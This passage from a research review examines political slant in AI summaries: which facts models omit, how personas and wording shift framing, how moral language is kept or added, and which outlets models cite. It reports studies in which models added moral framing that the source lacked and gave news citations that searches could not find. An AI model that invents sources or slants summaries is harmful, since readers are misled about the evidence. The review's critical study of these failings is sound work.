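The prosecutor prompt included Swiss prosecutors' legal duty to consider evidence on both sides, and the judge prompt instructed the model to be impartial. Cho and colleagues conclude that summaries tended to favour the assigned role despite such instructions. The table only partly supports this conclusion. The prosecutor summaries were nearly even in their selection of facts, but their selection of reasoning was the least favourable to the defence.

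That might not be bias, because the prosecution won 57% of the criminal cases, and a faithful summary of an unsuccessful appeal has to spend more space on why it failed. The reasoning scores were also negative for the judge, the blog and no role. Cho and colleagues did not test the prosecutor prompt without its sentence about balance, so their experiment doesn't measure how much that sentence helped.

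### From law to news

Court decisions are an imperfect stand-in for news. The facts in a judgment have been through a trial, and the court records only those that nobody disputed or that one party proved, while news reports mix established facts with claims still in dispute. A court case also has two parties with opposing interests, which makes it fairly easy to say whom a fact helps. A news story about immigration may have a dozen interested groups, and a fact that helps one conservative argument may hurt another.

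The roles also differ, since a defence attorney has a professional duty to argue for a client, whereas a conservative reader may want to know the strongest facts against a conservative policy. The legal summaries were also several times longer than those in the test of nine models, which ran to about 75 words. Shorter summaries have to leave out more facts, so political prompts might produce a larger difference in the facts included than legal roles did. The difference could also be smaller if every summary had room only for the main event.

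Cho and colleagues worry that models will infer a user's role from past conversations and adapt summaries without being asked. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) provides some evidence of this outside law, although it tested answers to questions, not summaries. It gave ChatGPT information about imaginary Republican and Democratic voters through its memory and custom instructions, then asked about topics the information did not cover. Answers for the Republican voters tended to focus more on economic results. The news stories ChatGPT offered also differed between voters, but they changed when the same account repeated the question, so some of the difference was probably ordinary variation.

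### Finding the left and right positions in mixed passages

A model can also omit points because it misreads which side they belong to, or because of where they appear in the text. Deas and McKeown (2025), in *Summarization of Opinionated Political Documents with Varied Perspectives*, tested this with PoliSum, a dataset of 907 political controversies from The Flip Side, a US publication that presents left and right commentary side by side. For each controversy, a model received about five short opinion passages from each side, in mixed order and without labels, and had to write one sentence on the left's position and one on the right's. This task involves reporting what others think, which is easier to check than writing as a partisan.

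The weaker models often failed to separate the two sides. T5, Flan-T5 and Mistral 7B took about as much wording from left-leaning as from right-leaning passages, whichever position they were meant to summarize. BART took more from the right-leaning passages for both positions. GPT-4o and the Llama 3 models drew mainly on passages from the correct side.

Even these better models relied on a few passages and ignored the rest. When the topic was Amy Coney Barrett's confirmation to the Supreme Court, GPT-4o, Mixtral and Mistral all built the right's position around the claim that Republicans had broken no norms. The human-written summary said only that the right applauded her confirmation. All eleven models took the most wording from the first passage. Deas and McKeown had shuffled the passages within each side and tried both sides in first place, so a passage's position did not reflect its importance.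 This tendency was weakest in GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, but still stronger than in the human-written summaries. Models also took more from longer passages, and less from those with very many or very few emotionally charged words.

Deas and McKeown also conclude that all the models had trouble summarizing the intended side faithfully. That finding is less secure because it relies on automatic scores that were sometimes badly wrong. On one 0-to-100 scale, a left summary of the attorney general's testimony about the Mueller report scored 0.8 and the matching right summary scored 94.4, although Deas and McKeown found no noticeable error in either. Political science students rated GPT-4o's summaries above the human-written ones, but GPT-4o's were twice as long. The newest models tested date from 2024, and later ones may rely less on the first passage.

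A fact's position in the source can affect any test of political selection. If a news article puts the government's case first and the opposition's last, a model that favours early text will drop opposition facts regardless of the prompt. A researcher who doesn't vary the order could mistake this for a political preference.

### When an omission is slanted

The case for calling some omissions slanted has three premises:

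1. Every summary omits facts.
2. Omission becomes slanted when a summary drops one side's facts more often than equally important facts of the other side.
3. People can judge the importance of a fact apart from their political or moral viewpoint.

If all three premises hold, a critic can show that a summary is slanted without taking a side in the dispute. The favourability score in the legal study applies the comparison in the second premise but not the condition that the facts be equally important, so a negative score for a lost appeal is hard to interpret.

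The third premise is the doubtful one, because a moral outlook is partly a view of what matters. In summarizing the minimum-wage report, someone who thinks policy should above all help the worst off will put the fall in poverty near the top, while someone who thinks the state should not price people out of work will put the lost jobs there. Neither has made a factual mistake. Each could say that their summary contains the most important facts, and that a critic who calls it slanted is just applying a different moral ranking.

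*Media Bias Detector* (2025), which describes a tool for comparing news publishers, similarly argues that there is generally no true value against which to measure the bias of a single article. It argues that people who see bias in an article are implicitly treating their own opinions as the truth. The disagreement among experts about astrophysics papers also supports this view, since those experts had no political reason to differ.

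People who rank two facts differently can still agree that both belong in a fair account, and that some omissions mislead. *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (2026) defines bias by omission as leaving out important facts that a reasonable reader would need to interpret the main claim fairly. In one of its examples, an article reports that a city's spending on administration rose by 20%, but omits that the city had redefined the category and that most of the increase was an accounting change. The mayor's supporters and opponents should both want to know the omitted facts.

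The same test works for part of the minimum-wage example. Whatever they think of the policy, readers of the left-wing summary need to know that some of the 17 million affected workers would lose their jobs. The test is much less useful for deciding whether the deficit matters more than poverty, because leaving out the deficit does not change the meaning of anything else in the summary.

### Counting who reports a fact

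A common reply to the objection is that there is public evidence of which facts are important. If outlets of every leaning report a fact, it is probably important to people with very different outlooks, and leaving it out of a summary requires a better reason than preference.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *All Things Considered*, used this idea to find partisan events, which an outlet reports selectively because they help its side or hurt the other. Their software extracts events from articles on the same story and matches them by wording. It then learns to predict each outlet's leaning from a subset of events that it selects, and training discourages it from selecting events that both sides report. The selected events are its predictions of which ones are partisan.

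To check the software's guesses, annotators read 50 articles about a mass shooting in Texas and the overturning of *Roe v. Wade*, and marked 828 partisan events. Of the partisan events in left-leaning articles, 98% appeared only on that side, and the figure for right-leaning articles was 95%. These percentages would be more informative alongside the same figures for non-partisan events, since two articles on one story always differ in many details. The software performed poorly. Its best F1 score, which combines the share of partisan events it found with the share of its guesses that were correct, was 34 out of 100, compared with 29 for random guessing.

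Zou and colleagues offer better support for the reply. When an outlet reported an event that hurt its own side, the other side's outlet was more likely to have reported it too. An editor has little partisan reason to print such an event, so its importance is a natural explanation for the coverage. However, right-leaning outlets had usually reported the events that left-leaning outlets printed against their own side, while left-leaning outlets did the same for the right less often.

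Counting which outlets report a fact can still give the wrong answer about slant. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, *The Washington Post* and the *New York Post* both reported President Biden's remark that nobody could buy a cannon when the Second Amendment was passed, but only the *New York Post* added that fact-checkers had repeatedly declared this false. The correction would be counted as a partisan addition because only one of the two outlets included it. However, *The Washington Post*'s omission looks slanted if the test is what a reasonable reader needs.

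Jaradat, Zhang and Li (2024), in *On Context-aware Detection of Cherry-picking in News Reporting*, argue that a statement is important if it is a key piece of evidence, even if few outlets print it. They gathered articles on 82 controversial events from 41 outlets. Ten annotators, all from one university laboratory, read an article on each event from a source rated least biased, such as Reuters, and then judged how important statements from other articles were. A model trained on these judgments distinguished very important statements from the rest with 90% accuracy. A method that relied on repetition across articles did worse than the other models.

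The detector collects every statement that any outlet made about an event, keeps the important ones, and lists those missing from a given article. The model judged importance about as well from a summary of one left-leaning and one right-leaning article as from a neutral article, which is some evidence that opposing sources can together show which statements are important.

Some features of this method make the third premise look better supported than it is. The annotators had just read Reuters, so they may have learned from its editors what was important. Jaradat and colleagues also discarded statements on which fewer than 75% of annotators agreed, which are the ones where moral outlook is most likely to affect the judgment. The detector also doesn't check whether the missing statements favour one side, so an outlet that left out five important facts from each side would get the same score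 as one that left out ten from the left. On 2,453 other events, the correlation between an outlet's average number of missing statements and the strength of its AllSides rating was only 0.32 and narrowly missed statistical significance.

The third premise therefore holds for only some facts. Researchers can use shared reporting, the needs of a reasonable reader and the judgment of mixed annotators to identify a core that a fair summary should contain, but not to rank all the other facts. They can still measure how the instruction changed a model's selection by applying one fixed ranking to both its left and right summaries and comparing the results, even if others would rank the facts differently.

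### A fact cut for length

A left summary of the minimum-wage report may leave out the effect on prices only because the model ran out of space. One way to check is to ask for a longer left summary and see whether it includes the effect, as in the salience study. Another is to ask for a right summary of the same length as the first. If that also leaves out prices, the left viewpoint is probably not the reason.

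A length limit explains why a summary leaves out some facts, but not why those facts always favour the same side. For example, a model might drop a bill's effect on the deficit before its effect on poverty every time the limit tightens. Its long summaries would then look even-handed, while its short ones would favour the bill. Testing at several lengths would reveal this pattern, which testing at one length could miss.

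A model's choices vary a little from one attempt to the next, so a fact missing from one summary might appear in another. An omission is therefore weak evidence of slant unless it recurs across attempts or any reasonable summary would include the fact.

### A fact that the default summary also drops

If neither the left summary nor the default summary mentions the deficit, the left instruction didn't cause the omission, because the model would have omitted the deficit anyway. The omission may still be slanted, since a default summary can have its own lean.

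In the legal study, the direction in which the defence attorney's summaries tilt depends on what they are compared with. According to GPT-4o's labels, they favoured the defence by 1.2 points on facts relative to the decisions themselves, while the summaries with no role favoured it by 4.7. Compared with the summaries with no role, the defence attorney's summaries therefore tilted 3.5 points against the defence, even though they were written to help it.

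In news summaries, the default lean seems to depend on the product. Xia and colleagues found that Microsoft Edge reduced the slant of 53% of right-leaning articles but only 34% of left-leaning ones, while Google Chrome and Perplexity's Comet treated the two sides about equally. They measured slant in framing and tone and did not count missing facts, so their finding is only a reason not to assume that defaults treat both sides equally.

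Comparing summaries with each other can't reveal a fact that all of them omit. *NewsLens* (Bose, 2026) tried to identify such facts by having small models read an article once as a progressive and once as a conservative, then list what each reading missed and what both missed. This was a demonstration on only 15 articles. The models also saw only the article, so they could supply missing facts from outside it only from memory. A summary can be checked more reliably against the original document, which contains every fact the model could have kept.

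### Obeying an instruction or weighing evidence differently

A model told to write as a conservative might evaluate the evidence as it would without that instruction, but write what the user wants. Or the persona might change how the model evaluates the evidence, so that it rates facts helpful to the left as weaker or less relevant. Psychologists call the human version motivated reasoning, in which people process information in a way that leads to the conclusion they already favour.

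Cho and colleagues use this term for their results, but most of them can be explained by the model following instructions, since the attorney prompts told it to argue for a client and it did. The prosecutor prompt is more informative because it combined a partisan-sounding role with a request for fairness. Under that prompt, the model selected reasoning that was less favourable to the defence than under the judge prompt, by 2.2 points on one evaluator's labels and 0.8 on the other's. Those gaps are well within the variation between evaluation set-ups, so they are weak evidence that the role changed the model's judgment.

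A persona can impair a model's reasoning as well as change its tone. In *Bias Runs Deep* (2023), a model scored 33% lower on average on reasoning tasks when it adopted the persona of a physically disabled person than when it adopted that of an able-bodied person. The persona had no bearing on the correct answers, and the lower scores reflected a false stereotype. However, the persona was not political, and the models are now old.

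*Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) tested political motivation without personas. The researchers repeated four human experiments on ten models, using the original texts and questions. In one of the original experiments, people read about an energy law and which party supported it. Some were also told that they would later have to justify their party affiliation, and this moved their opinions towards their party's position. The models did not reproduce the human pattern. The highest correlation between a model's average answers and people's was 0.53, and most were much lower. Several models declined to answer so often that the researchers could not make the comparison.

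We can infer little from that result about a model with a conservative persona, because the reminder of party loyalty was given to a model with no assigned party. Pate and colleagues cite Dash and colleagues (2025), who found that assigning models traits such as political affiliation did affect how they performed tasks. Researchers have so far done little to test whether a political persona changes how a model weighs the facts in a document.

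Asking the persona which facts it finds important would not reliably show why the model leaves some out. In the salience study, models' own ratings of importance were a poor guide to what they put in their summaries, with a correlation of 0.56 at best. Pate and colleagues also found that models' ratings of arguments did not always match the opinions they then gave. A better test would keep the conservative persona, ask for a neutral summary, and count the facts. If the left-favouring facts returned, the model had probably omitted them earlier to follow the persona instruction. If they were still missing, the persona had probably changed what the model treats as important, and asking for balance would not be enough to restore them.

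## How wording changes when the facts stay the same

The two summaries below, invented for illustration, both use the Bill, Poverty and Jobs facts from the minimum-wage example but word them differently:

> The Raise the Wage Act would finally raise the federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour by June 2025. In 2025, it would lift 0.9 million people out of poverty, while employment would be 1.4 million lower.

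> The Raise the Wage Act would force employers to pay at least $15 an hour by June 2025, up from the federal minimum of $7.25. In 2025, it would destroy 1.4 million jobs and reduce the number of people in poverty by just 0.9 million.

They would score the same on a count of facts because they differ only in framing by wording, which means the words, grammar and order in which a text states a fixed set of atomic facts. *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* distinguishes two ways such wording can be politically biased. It can evaluate the facts, as "finally" and "just" do here. It can also interpret them, pushing readers towards one reading when the facts would reasonably support several, for example by calling a political event a "success" or an "attack".

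### Does "admitted" add a claim?

Suppose a minister tells parliament that a programme cost more than planned. One summary uses the verb "said" and another uses "admitted". The words differ in tone, but "admitted" also implies that the overspending is real, that it reflects badly on her, and perhaps that she was reluctant to disclose it. If she volunteered the figure and an earthquake caused the extra cost, she could fairly object to "admitted".

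Her objection suggests that a replacement adds a claim if the new sentence could be false while the old one is true. "Admitted" adds a claim, because someone could check whether the minister was at fault or had kept quiet. "Just 0.9 million" does not, because no record could show whether 0.9 million is a small number.

Spinde and colleagues classify "claimed" as epistemological bias, meaning language that subtly affects how believable a position seems. The word invites doubt without giving a reason for it. They also list factive verbs, which presuppose that what follows is true. For example, writing that a senator "realized" the bill would eliminate jobs presents the job losses as fact, while "believed" leaves the question open.

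The answer affects measurement, because programs that compare summaries fact by fact first split them into atomic facts. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes a splitting method that tells the model to keep the original reporting verb. Its list includes "said", "claimed", "acknowledged" and "admitted", but not "lied" or "recanted", which have stronger implications. Under this rule the two sentences about the minister produce different claims, and a second program has to decide whether they match. A lenient program would miss the slanted verb, while a strict one would report that the second summary had dropped one fact and added another. Two studies could therefore disagree about whether the same summary is slanted in its facts or in its wording.

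Grammar can also change what a sentence emphasizes or leaves out. "Police shot three protesters" and "Three protesters were shot by police" state the same fact, but the second puts the police last. "Three protesters were shot" leaves out who fired, so it is an omission even though it looks like a stylistic choice.

### Rewriting news with the facts held fixed

*Recognizing Is Not Reversing* (Liu, 2026) tested whether models can undo a change of wording when the facts stay the same. It used 60 English news articles of 180 to 260 words, each with a list of six to ten atomic facts. The language model GLM-5.2 rewrote every article in nine ways to make a chosen person or group look better or worse without adding or removing facts. Some rewrites changed two, four or six evaluative words. Others changed the grammatical subject, switched between active and passive, or made the source of a statement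 more or less prominent, but kept it clear who had done what. The rest changed the order of the information, and the most extensive of these reorganized the whole article.

Three other models (DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen Plus and Kimi K2.6) received the rewritten articles without the originals. They had to identify the framing and then write a version with as little of it as possible. Their versions scored about 0.84 out of 1 for preserving the facts but undid only 4.4% to 6.8% of the edits. Models undid only 7.1% of the edits even when they correctly identified both the kind of framing and its direction.

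The models were best at detecting evaluative words and worst at restoring the original order, where they undid 1.2% to 3.8% of the edits. Kimi recognized the framing most often, but it also reported framing in 75% of the unaltered articles. Some of those reports may have been right, since ordinary news articles also have framing.

The low scores for order are partly unavoidable. A model that has never seen the original can't know which fact came first, and a fair article could open with any of several. But a model can replace a loaded word with a plain one without knowing the original word, and the three models still undid only 4.1% to 7.8% of the evaluative-word edits. Liu gives no detailed rule for deciding when an edit has been undone, so the exact figures may not be reliable. The result is still a reason to doubt that asking a model for a neutral rewrite will remove slanted wording, even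 if the model can describe the slant.

### An encyclopedia written under three personas

Liu's rewrites favoured or disfavoured particular people, not the left or the right. The largest experiment on political wording used encyclopedia articles instead of summaries. For *LLMpedia* (2026), Saeed and Razniewski had GPT-5 mini, Llama 3.3 70B and a version of DeepSeek V3 write articles from memory. The persona experiment covered the US civil rights movement, Dutch colonization in Southeast Asia and ancient Babylon, the last intended as a politically neutral control. Each model wrote about 1,000 articles per topic under each of three personas, or roughly 27,000 in all.

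Under the left-leaning persona, the model had to foreground structural inequality and marginalized perspectives. Under the conservative one, it had to emphasize institutional continuity, traditional values and the established social order. Under the third, it had to write neutral, evidence-based prose without advocacy. "Foreground" and "emphasize" are instructions about content as well as style, so the personas were bound to change more than vocabulary.

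Saeed and Razniewski measured wording with fixed word lists, one for each of 24 dimensions such as criticism of colonialism or praise of military heroism. An article's score on a dimension is

score = 1,000 × (words in the article that are on the list) / (content words in the article)

For each model and topic, they randomly chose 30 subjects that had an article under all three personas, and compared the personas in pairs. Three models, three topics, three pairs and 24 dimensions make 648 comparisons. To guard against chance findings, they required a p-value below 0.05/648, or about 0.00008, and 37 comparisons passed. This low proportion doesn't show that the personas usually had no effect, because the threshold is very strict for 30 pairs of articles and many of the lists had little to do with the topic, such as a list of Babylonian gods and myths applied to articles on civil rights.

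In articles on Dutch colonization, the left-leaning persona used more words from a list that includes "exploitation", "plunder" and "dispossession" than the conservative persona did. The gap was 5.6 per 1,000 words in one comparison, but only 1.4 (3.5 against 2.1) when averaged over all the sampled articles on this topic. Each comparison covered one model, so the larger figure probably comes from the model whose wording changed most. The articles averaged roughly 900 words, so the difference was about five words per article at its largest and about one on average. The conservative persona used more words such as "development", "trade" and "order" (3.8 per 1,000 against 2.4).

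Saeed and Razniewski repeated the analysis on quantum physics and the Japanese manga series *One Piece*, and found only six significant differences. They conclude that personas change the framing where a subject has political content. The next table shows the differences they list for each topic. For the first three topics, it leaves out differences smaller than one word per 1,000 and those on lists unrelated to the topic.

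| Topic | Significant differences | Largest difference per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch colonization | 8 | 5.6 |
| US civil rights | 7 | 5.5 |
| Ancient Babylon | 6 | 6.0 |
| *One Piece* | 5 | 10.3 |
| Quantum physics | 1 | 3.9 |

The contrast between 37 and six is weaker than it looks, partly because the second analysis used two models and two topics, so there were fewer chances to find differences. Personas also affected vocabulary on topics that aren't politically contested. Babylon had nearly as many differences as the contested topics, although they concerned myths, great rulers and scholarly language rather than left-right politics. *One Piece* had the largest difference, which Saeed and Razniewski attribute to its story of freedom and tyranny and to the broader word lists they used for it. Quantum physics was the only topic where the personas changed almost nothing.

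### What the word lists count

Word lists have a clear advantage over an LLM judge because anyone can read them and repeat the count. But their scores combine the choice of facts with the choice of words. The list for criticism of colonialism, for example, contains "massacre", "uprising" and "slavery" alongside "exploitation", so an article that reports a massacre scores higher than one that leaves it out, even if both are written in the same dry style.

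The civil rights lists have a worse problem. The conservative list contains "dr", "king", "reverend" and "church", so an article scores as more conservative for naming Dr King. The progressive list contains "white", "march", "jim" and "crow", which are hard to avoid in any account of segregation. In the significant comparisons, the neutral persona outscored the left-leaning one by 5.5 words per 1,000 on the conservative list, and the conservative one by 5.4 on the progressive list. Saeed and Razniewski's explanation, that a neutral article covers the vocabulary of both sides, is plausible, but it means the lists partly measure how much of the subject an article covers.

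A word list also doesn't account for who is speaking or what the sentence means. "Historians rejected the charge of exploitation" scores the same as "Exploitation was widespread". *LLMPEDIA* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026), a second paper that demonstrates the encyclopedia's website, compares three versions of an article on the Malay people. It counts 13 words from the left-leaning lists in one version and two in the neutral version. Its examples are kinship, customary law and rulers, which few readers would recognize as left-wing language.

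A researcher can build the word lists from the summaries instead of choosing them in advance, by ranking words according to how much more often they occur in left summaries than in right ones. Kennedy and colleagues cite a well-known method of this kind. It would avoid arbitrary lists, but it would still mix differences in wording with differences in facts, because a summary that includes poverty will use the word "poverty". To isolate wording, a researcher could give a model a short list of atomic facts, require it to use all of them, and compare the words it chose under left and right instructions. No published study appears to have done this.

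Counting changed words may also overstate their effect on readers. In *Can AI Debias the News?*, Feroz and Kunst (2026) had a model replace emotive words in liberal headlines with milder synonyms. This did not raise conservative readers' trust in the headlines, but a deeper reframing did.

### Equal accuracy and different facts

Saeed and Razniewski also checked whether the personas made the articles less accurate. GPT-4.1 nano extracted up to ten claims from each article in a sample and compared them with Wikipedia, labelling each one supported, refuted or impossible to settle from the evidence. They calculated precision as

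precision = supported claims / (supported claims + refuted claims)

For the same model and topic, precision differed by at most 3.6 percentage points between personas. Saeed and Razniewski conclude that a persona changes what an article says but not how accurate it is. This is good evidence that a political persona doesn't necessarily make a model invent things. It doesn't show that the articles included the same facts, because two articles can both be accurate without sharing any facts.

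Several of their other results suggest that the facts did change. GPT-5 mini gave the same subject almost entirely different section headings under different personas, with an overlap of 0.02 to 0.06 on a scale where 1 means identical headings. On civil rights, the left-leaning articles mentioned Malcolm X and the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee more often, while the conservative ones mentioned Abraham Lincoln and Congress more often. Llama kept nearly the same headings under each persona (0.77 to 0.98), so its articles may come closer to testing wording alone, although they shared few three-word phrases.

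Precision ignores claims that Wikipedia neither confirmed nor contradicted, and the share of these claims also varied by persona. In GPT-5 mini's articles on Dutch colonization, it was 19.4% under the conservative persona and 27.9% under the left-leaning one. Part of this gap may be because the samples did not contain the same subjects for each persona.

The experiment couldn't have measured omission the way a summary study can, because the models had no source document and therefore no fixed set of facts to omit from. The persona also influenced which linked subjects the model selected for articles, before it wrote them. The word comparison used only subjects that all three personas had covered, so if a left-leaning run created an article on a peasant revolt and a conservative run did not, the comparison excluded that article. Saeed and Razniewski state that they did not measure omission,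 completeness or neutrality.

A model has less freedom when it summarizes a document than when it writes an article, because the document supplies the facts and often the vocabulary. Political personas might therefore change the wording of summaries less than they changed the wording of these articles. They could also change it more, since a model that has to keep the main facts may express the viewpoint mostly through its choice of words.

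### Moral wording in news summaries

Moral language is a large part of political framing. Moral foundations theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph began to develop in 2004, groups moral judgments under five intuitive concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Each has a virtue and a matching vice, such as loyalty and betrayal. Psychologists using the theory have found that American liberals rely mostly on care and fairness, while conservatives draw more evenly on all five. A writer appealing to care might call a border policy "cruel", while one appealing to authority might call the same policy a defence of "law and order".

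A summarizer can drop the morally charged words that a journalist writes or quotes. *News is More than a Collection of Facts* (Liscio, Lorandi and Murukannaiah, 2025) examines how to make models keep them. The study used 400 news articles in which annotators had marked the words for events as morally charged or neutral, and set aside 60 of the articles for testing. Three models summarized each test article in at most 200 words under five prompts. The plain prompt asked only for a summary, and the direct prompt asked the model to preserve the author's moral framing. The other three also gave the model a list of moral words to keep, which came from the model, a classifier trained on the annotations, or the annotators.

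Liscio and colleagues then chose Llama 3 70B's summaries for human evaluation. Crowd workers highlighted the morally framed passages in an article and rated from 1 to 5 how well each summary preserved them. Eight media and communication researchers rated the summaries of 24 of the articles on the same scale.

| Prompt | Moral words kept (of about 19) | Crowd rating | Expert rating |
|---|---|---|---|
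| Plain | 5.9 | 3.15 | 2.83 |
| Direct | 6.5 | 3.22 | 3.46 |
| Model's own list | 7.3 | 3.20 | 3.67 |
| Classifier's list | 8.8 | 3.40 | 3.96 |
| Annotators' list | 10.0 | 3.33 | 3.71 |

The experts rated the plain summaries clearly lowest, but with so few articles, the differences among the other four prompts could be due to chance. The crowd saw smaller differences and preferred the summaries written with the lists from the classifier and the annotators. Those summaries were also about 20 words longer than the plain ones, which gave them more room for moral language, though length did not predict the crowd's ratings.

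The number of moral words that a summary kept did not predict the crowd's ratings either. Passages scored higher if the summary kept at least one of their moral words, but keeping more did not reliably raise the score. Perhaps a long list of words to preserve leaves less room for an article's main point. The result also weakens the case for measuring political framing by counting words, since the counts can differ from people's judgments.

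### Quotations and added morality

In the test articles, quotations made up 9% of the text but contained 16% of the morally charged words. One article reported that NGOs had condemned a US climate plan in strong terms. The summary "the NGOs criticized the US plan" would be accurate but would lose the strength of the condemnation. The articles contained 4.3 quotations on average, and the plain summaries contained 1.2. Prompts with word lists raised the average in summaries to between 3.3 and 4.0.

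Some of the extra quotations were poor. Protesters had called it "very regrettable" that the United States had taken "a negative stand". One summary quoted only two single words from this, describing the stand itself as "regrettable" and "negative". Both words were in the original, but the summary made "negative" part of the protesters' condemnation.

Models also moralized neutral passages. Liscio and colleagues sorted the reasons that experts gave for preferring one summary to another. Added moral framing accounted for 23.4% of the comments on summaries that used the model's own word list and 14.3% of those on the direct prompt, but only 2.6% for the plain prompt. One summary described a revelation as "a blow for the Trump campaign", though the article had not. Liscio and colleagues suggest that models without proper guidance may project their own moral biases onto neutral text, but added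 framing also made up 16.7% of the comments on the annotators' list, which gave the model more guidance than any other prompt. The figure for the classifier's list was 2.4%, though with 24 articles the difference between those two lists may be noise. It is safer to conclude that any mention of morality in a prompt can lead a model to add moral framing.

These results complicate comparisons between viewpoint-conditioned and default summaries. A default summary keeps fewer than a third of the article's moral words, partly because it is short. If a left summary of a left-leaning article contains more condemnation than the default summary, the model may have invented the condemnation or kept what the journalist wrote, and only checking the article can show which. Default summaries also aren't reliably more neutral than human ones. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) found that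 summaries from several models framed the news more often than human-written ones did.

### Summaries written from a moral outlook

Liscio and colleagues asked models to preserve a journalist's moral outlook rather than adopt one themselves. No published experiment appears to have had a model summarize the same document from several moral outlooks, such as one centred on care and another on loyalty. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) describes attempts to shift models towards particular moral foundations with persona prompts and by adding a vector to their activations. It measured the effect on answers to a moral questionnaire, not on summaries.

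The nearest evidence comes from generated arguments. *The Moral Debater* (Alshomary, El Baff and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that collects claims and evidence on a controversial topic, keeps those that match chosen moral foundations, and assembles them into an argument. The moral framing comes largely from selecting material, not from rewording it. A summarizer told to stress loyalty could likewise select facts about soldiers and allies, or it might describe the same facts other summaries include in the language of loyalty and betrayal. However, arguments are meant to be one-sided, so they can omit inconvenient evidence that a summary of the same material should mention.

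A political instruction may introduce moral language even if the prompt never mentions morality. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Simmons (2022) on "moral mimicry", in which models adapt their moral justifications to the apparent identity of the person prompting them. If this happens in summaries, a model told to write for conservatives may use the vocabulary of authority and sanctity because it associates those words with conservatives, whether or not they suit the story. Researchers could help separate political position from moral vocabulary by pairing them in unusual ways. They could ask for a summary that supports admitting more refugees in the language of loyalty to wartime allies, or one that supports stricter border controls in the language of care for trafficking victims. If the model reverted to each side's usual moral vocabulary, its representation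 of a political viewpoint would include a moral stereotype that the user had not requested.

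## Which sources and speakers are given prominence

The minimum-wage summaries all drew on a single report. An AI search engine asked about the same bill has to find its own material. It selects which documents to read (*retrieval*), which outlets to credit (*citation*), and which people to identify or quote (*naming*), and each choice affects whose account the reader gets.

Each of these choices can slant a summary even if every statement in it is true. If the search returns only articles based on employers' warnings, the model can summarize them accurately without mentioning poverty, and checking the summary against those articles would reveal no error. If Reuters and Fox News both report the 1.4 million lost jobs, the one the summary credits may affect how much readers trust the figure and which article they open next. A summary that quotes a restaurant owner by name but mentions workers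 only as a group gives only the employer's reasons in the speaker's own words. Quotations contain a disproportionate amount of moral language, so the choice of speaker also affects the summary's vocabulary.

Most research on these choices tested models with no viewpoint instruction, so it mainly describes their defaults.

### What a search returns

AI search engines usually combine a language model with a web search, so they can inherit the search engine's biases in which sources it shows. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) cites research showing that traditional search results concentrate on a few popular outlets, and that Google tends to show more left-leaning sources whatever the user's politics. The wording of the query also changes the political lean of the results. *Social and Political Framing in Search Engine Results* (2025) describes a test of this in which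 Google News, Bing News and DuckDuckGo News were given a left, a right and a neutral version of each query.

AI search engines often split a question into several searches of their own, so a viewpoint instruction could change what the model searches for before it has read anything. A model told to write for conservatives might search for "minimum wage job losses" instead of "minimum wage bill effects", and the user might never see the difference. No published experiment appears to have tested this.

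Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran the largest comparison of citations, *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*. They sent 55,936 queries to six AI search engines and to Google and Bing, and recorded only what users see. The AI engines cited 4.3 pages per answer on average, while the traditional ones returned 10.3 on their first page. Of all the domains in the results, 37% appeared only in the AI engines' answers. The outlets leaned left on average in all eight systems, according to Media Bias/Fact Check ratings, so the lean isn't unique to AI. The most common query topics were entertainment, society and sport, so these averages are a poor guide to political news.

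Each citation matters more when a response has few of them. Gemini cited only one rated website in 62% of its responses, and 6.4% of the websites it cited were rated far left. Grok cited nothing in 82% of its responses. Zhang and colleagues did not observe the retrieval step, so their data can't show whether a missing outlet was absent from the search results or was found but not cited.

### How an outlet's name affects selection

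Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, tested the choice between documents separately from the search. They gave twelve models pairs of equivalent short news articles, attached different outlets' names, and asked which article better met journalistic standards. An outlet's preference percentage is

preference = comparisons the outlet won / comparisons in which it appeared

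If outlet names had no effect on which article a model chose, every outlet would score about 50%. GPT-4.1 Mini's scores had a standard deviation of 18 percentage points. When the model was given only two names to rank, the standard deviation rose to 29 points, about what a strict ranking would produce. Asking a model which outlets are trustworthy therefore exaggerates how much their names affect its choice between articles.

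The researchers then used real coverage of 3,855 events from AllSides, with one left, one centre and one right article on each. The prompt told the model to act as an experienced news editor and choose one article to publish. The table shows the pattern in most of the larger models. The names had less effect on smaller models.

| Condition | What the model saw | Effect on its choices |
|---|---|---|
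| Outlet hidden | Titles and text only | It chose right-leaning articles less often than the others |
| Outlet shown | The true outlet as well | The gap widened |
| Outlets swapped | Another article's outlet name on the same text | Right-leaning articles did better under a left or centre outlet's name |
| Warned against bias | The true outlet, and an instruction to ignore preconceptions about outlets | Little changed, and some models chose left and centre articles more often |

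The swaps are the strongest evidence that outlet names matter, because the text stayed the same. But the model was asked about journalistic standards and told that a good article is unbiased, so an outlet's reputation was relevant, and a human editor might also have used it. The model also had to pick one article, whereas a summarizer can use all three. A model that favors one outlet when picking might also give its article more space in a summary, but the experiment did not test that.

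The cause of the models' preferences is unclear. They rank CNN and the BBC high and Fox News low, even though Fox News appears more often than CNN or the BBC in documents containing the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten large collections of training text.

Prompts may still change which sources a model selects, even though the warning failed. In another of the study's experiments, GPT-4.1 Nano chose the cheapest Amazon seller 48.4% of the time without guidance and 70% of the time when told to prioritize price. A viewpoint instruction is closer to the price instruction than to the warning, because it gives the model a standard to apply rather than a tendency to avoid. An instruction such as "Use the outlets that conservatives trust" might therefore work even though "do not be swayed" did not.

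A model without a search tool can credit an outlet it has not read. In *An Empirical Analysis of LLMs for Countering Misinformation*, Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025) told three models to support or rebut political claims using ten named outlets (four left-leaning, three centrist and three right-leaning). GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku cited mostly *The Washington Post*, *The New York Times* and CNN. But for 3,990 of GPT-4o mini's 4,096 complete citations, a news search found no headline resembling the one it gave. The citations show which outlets these 2024 models associate with credibility, not which evidence they used.

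### Who gets into a summary of a debate

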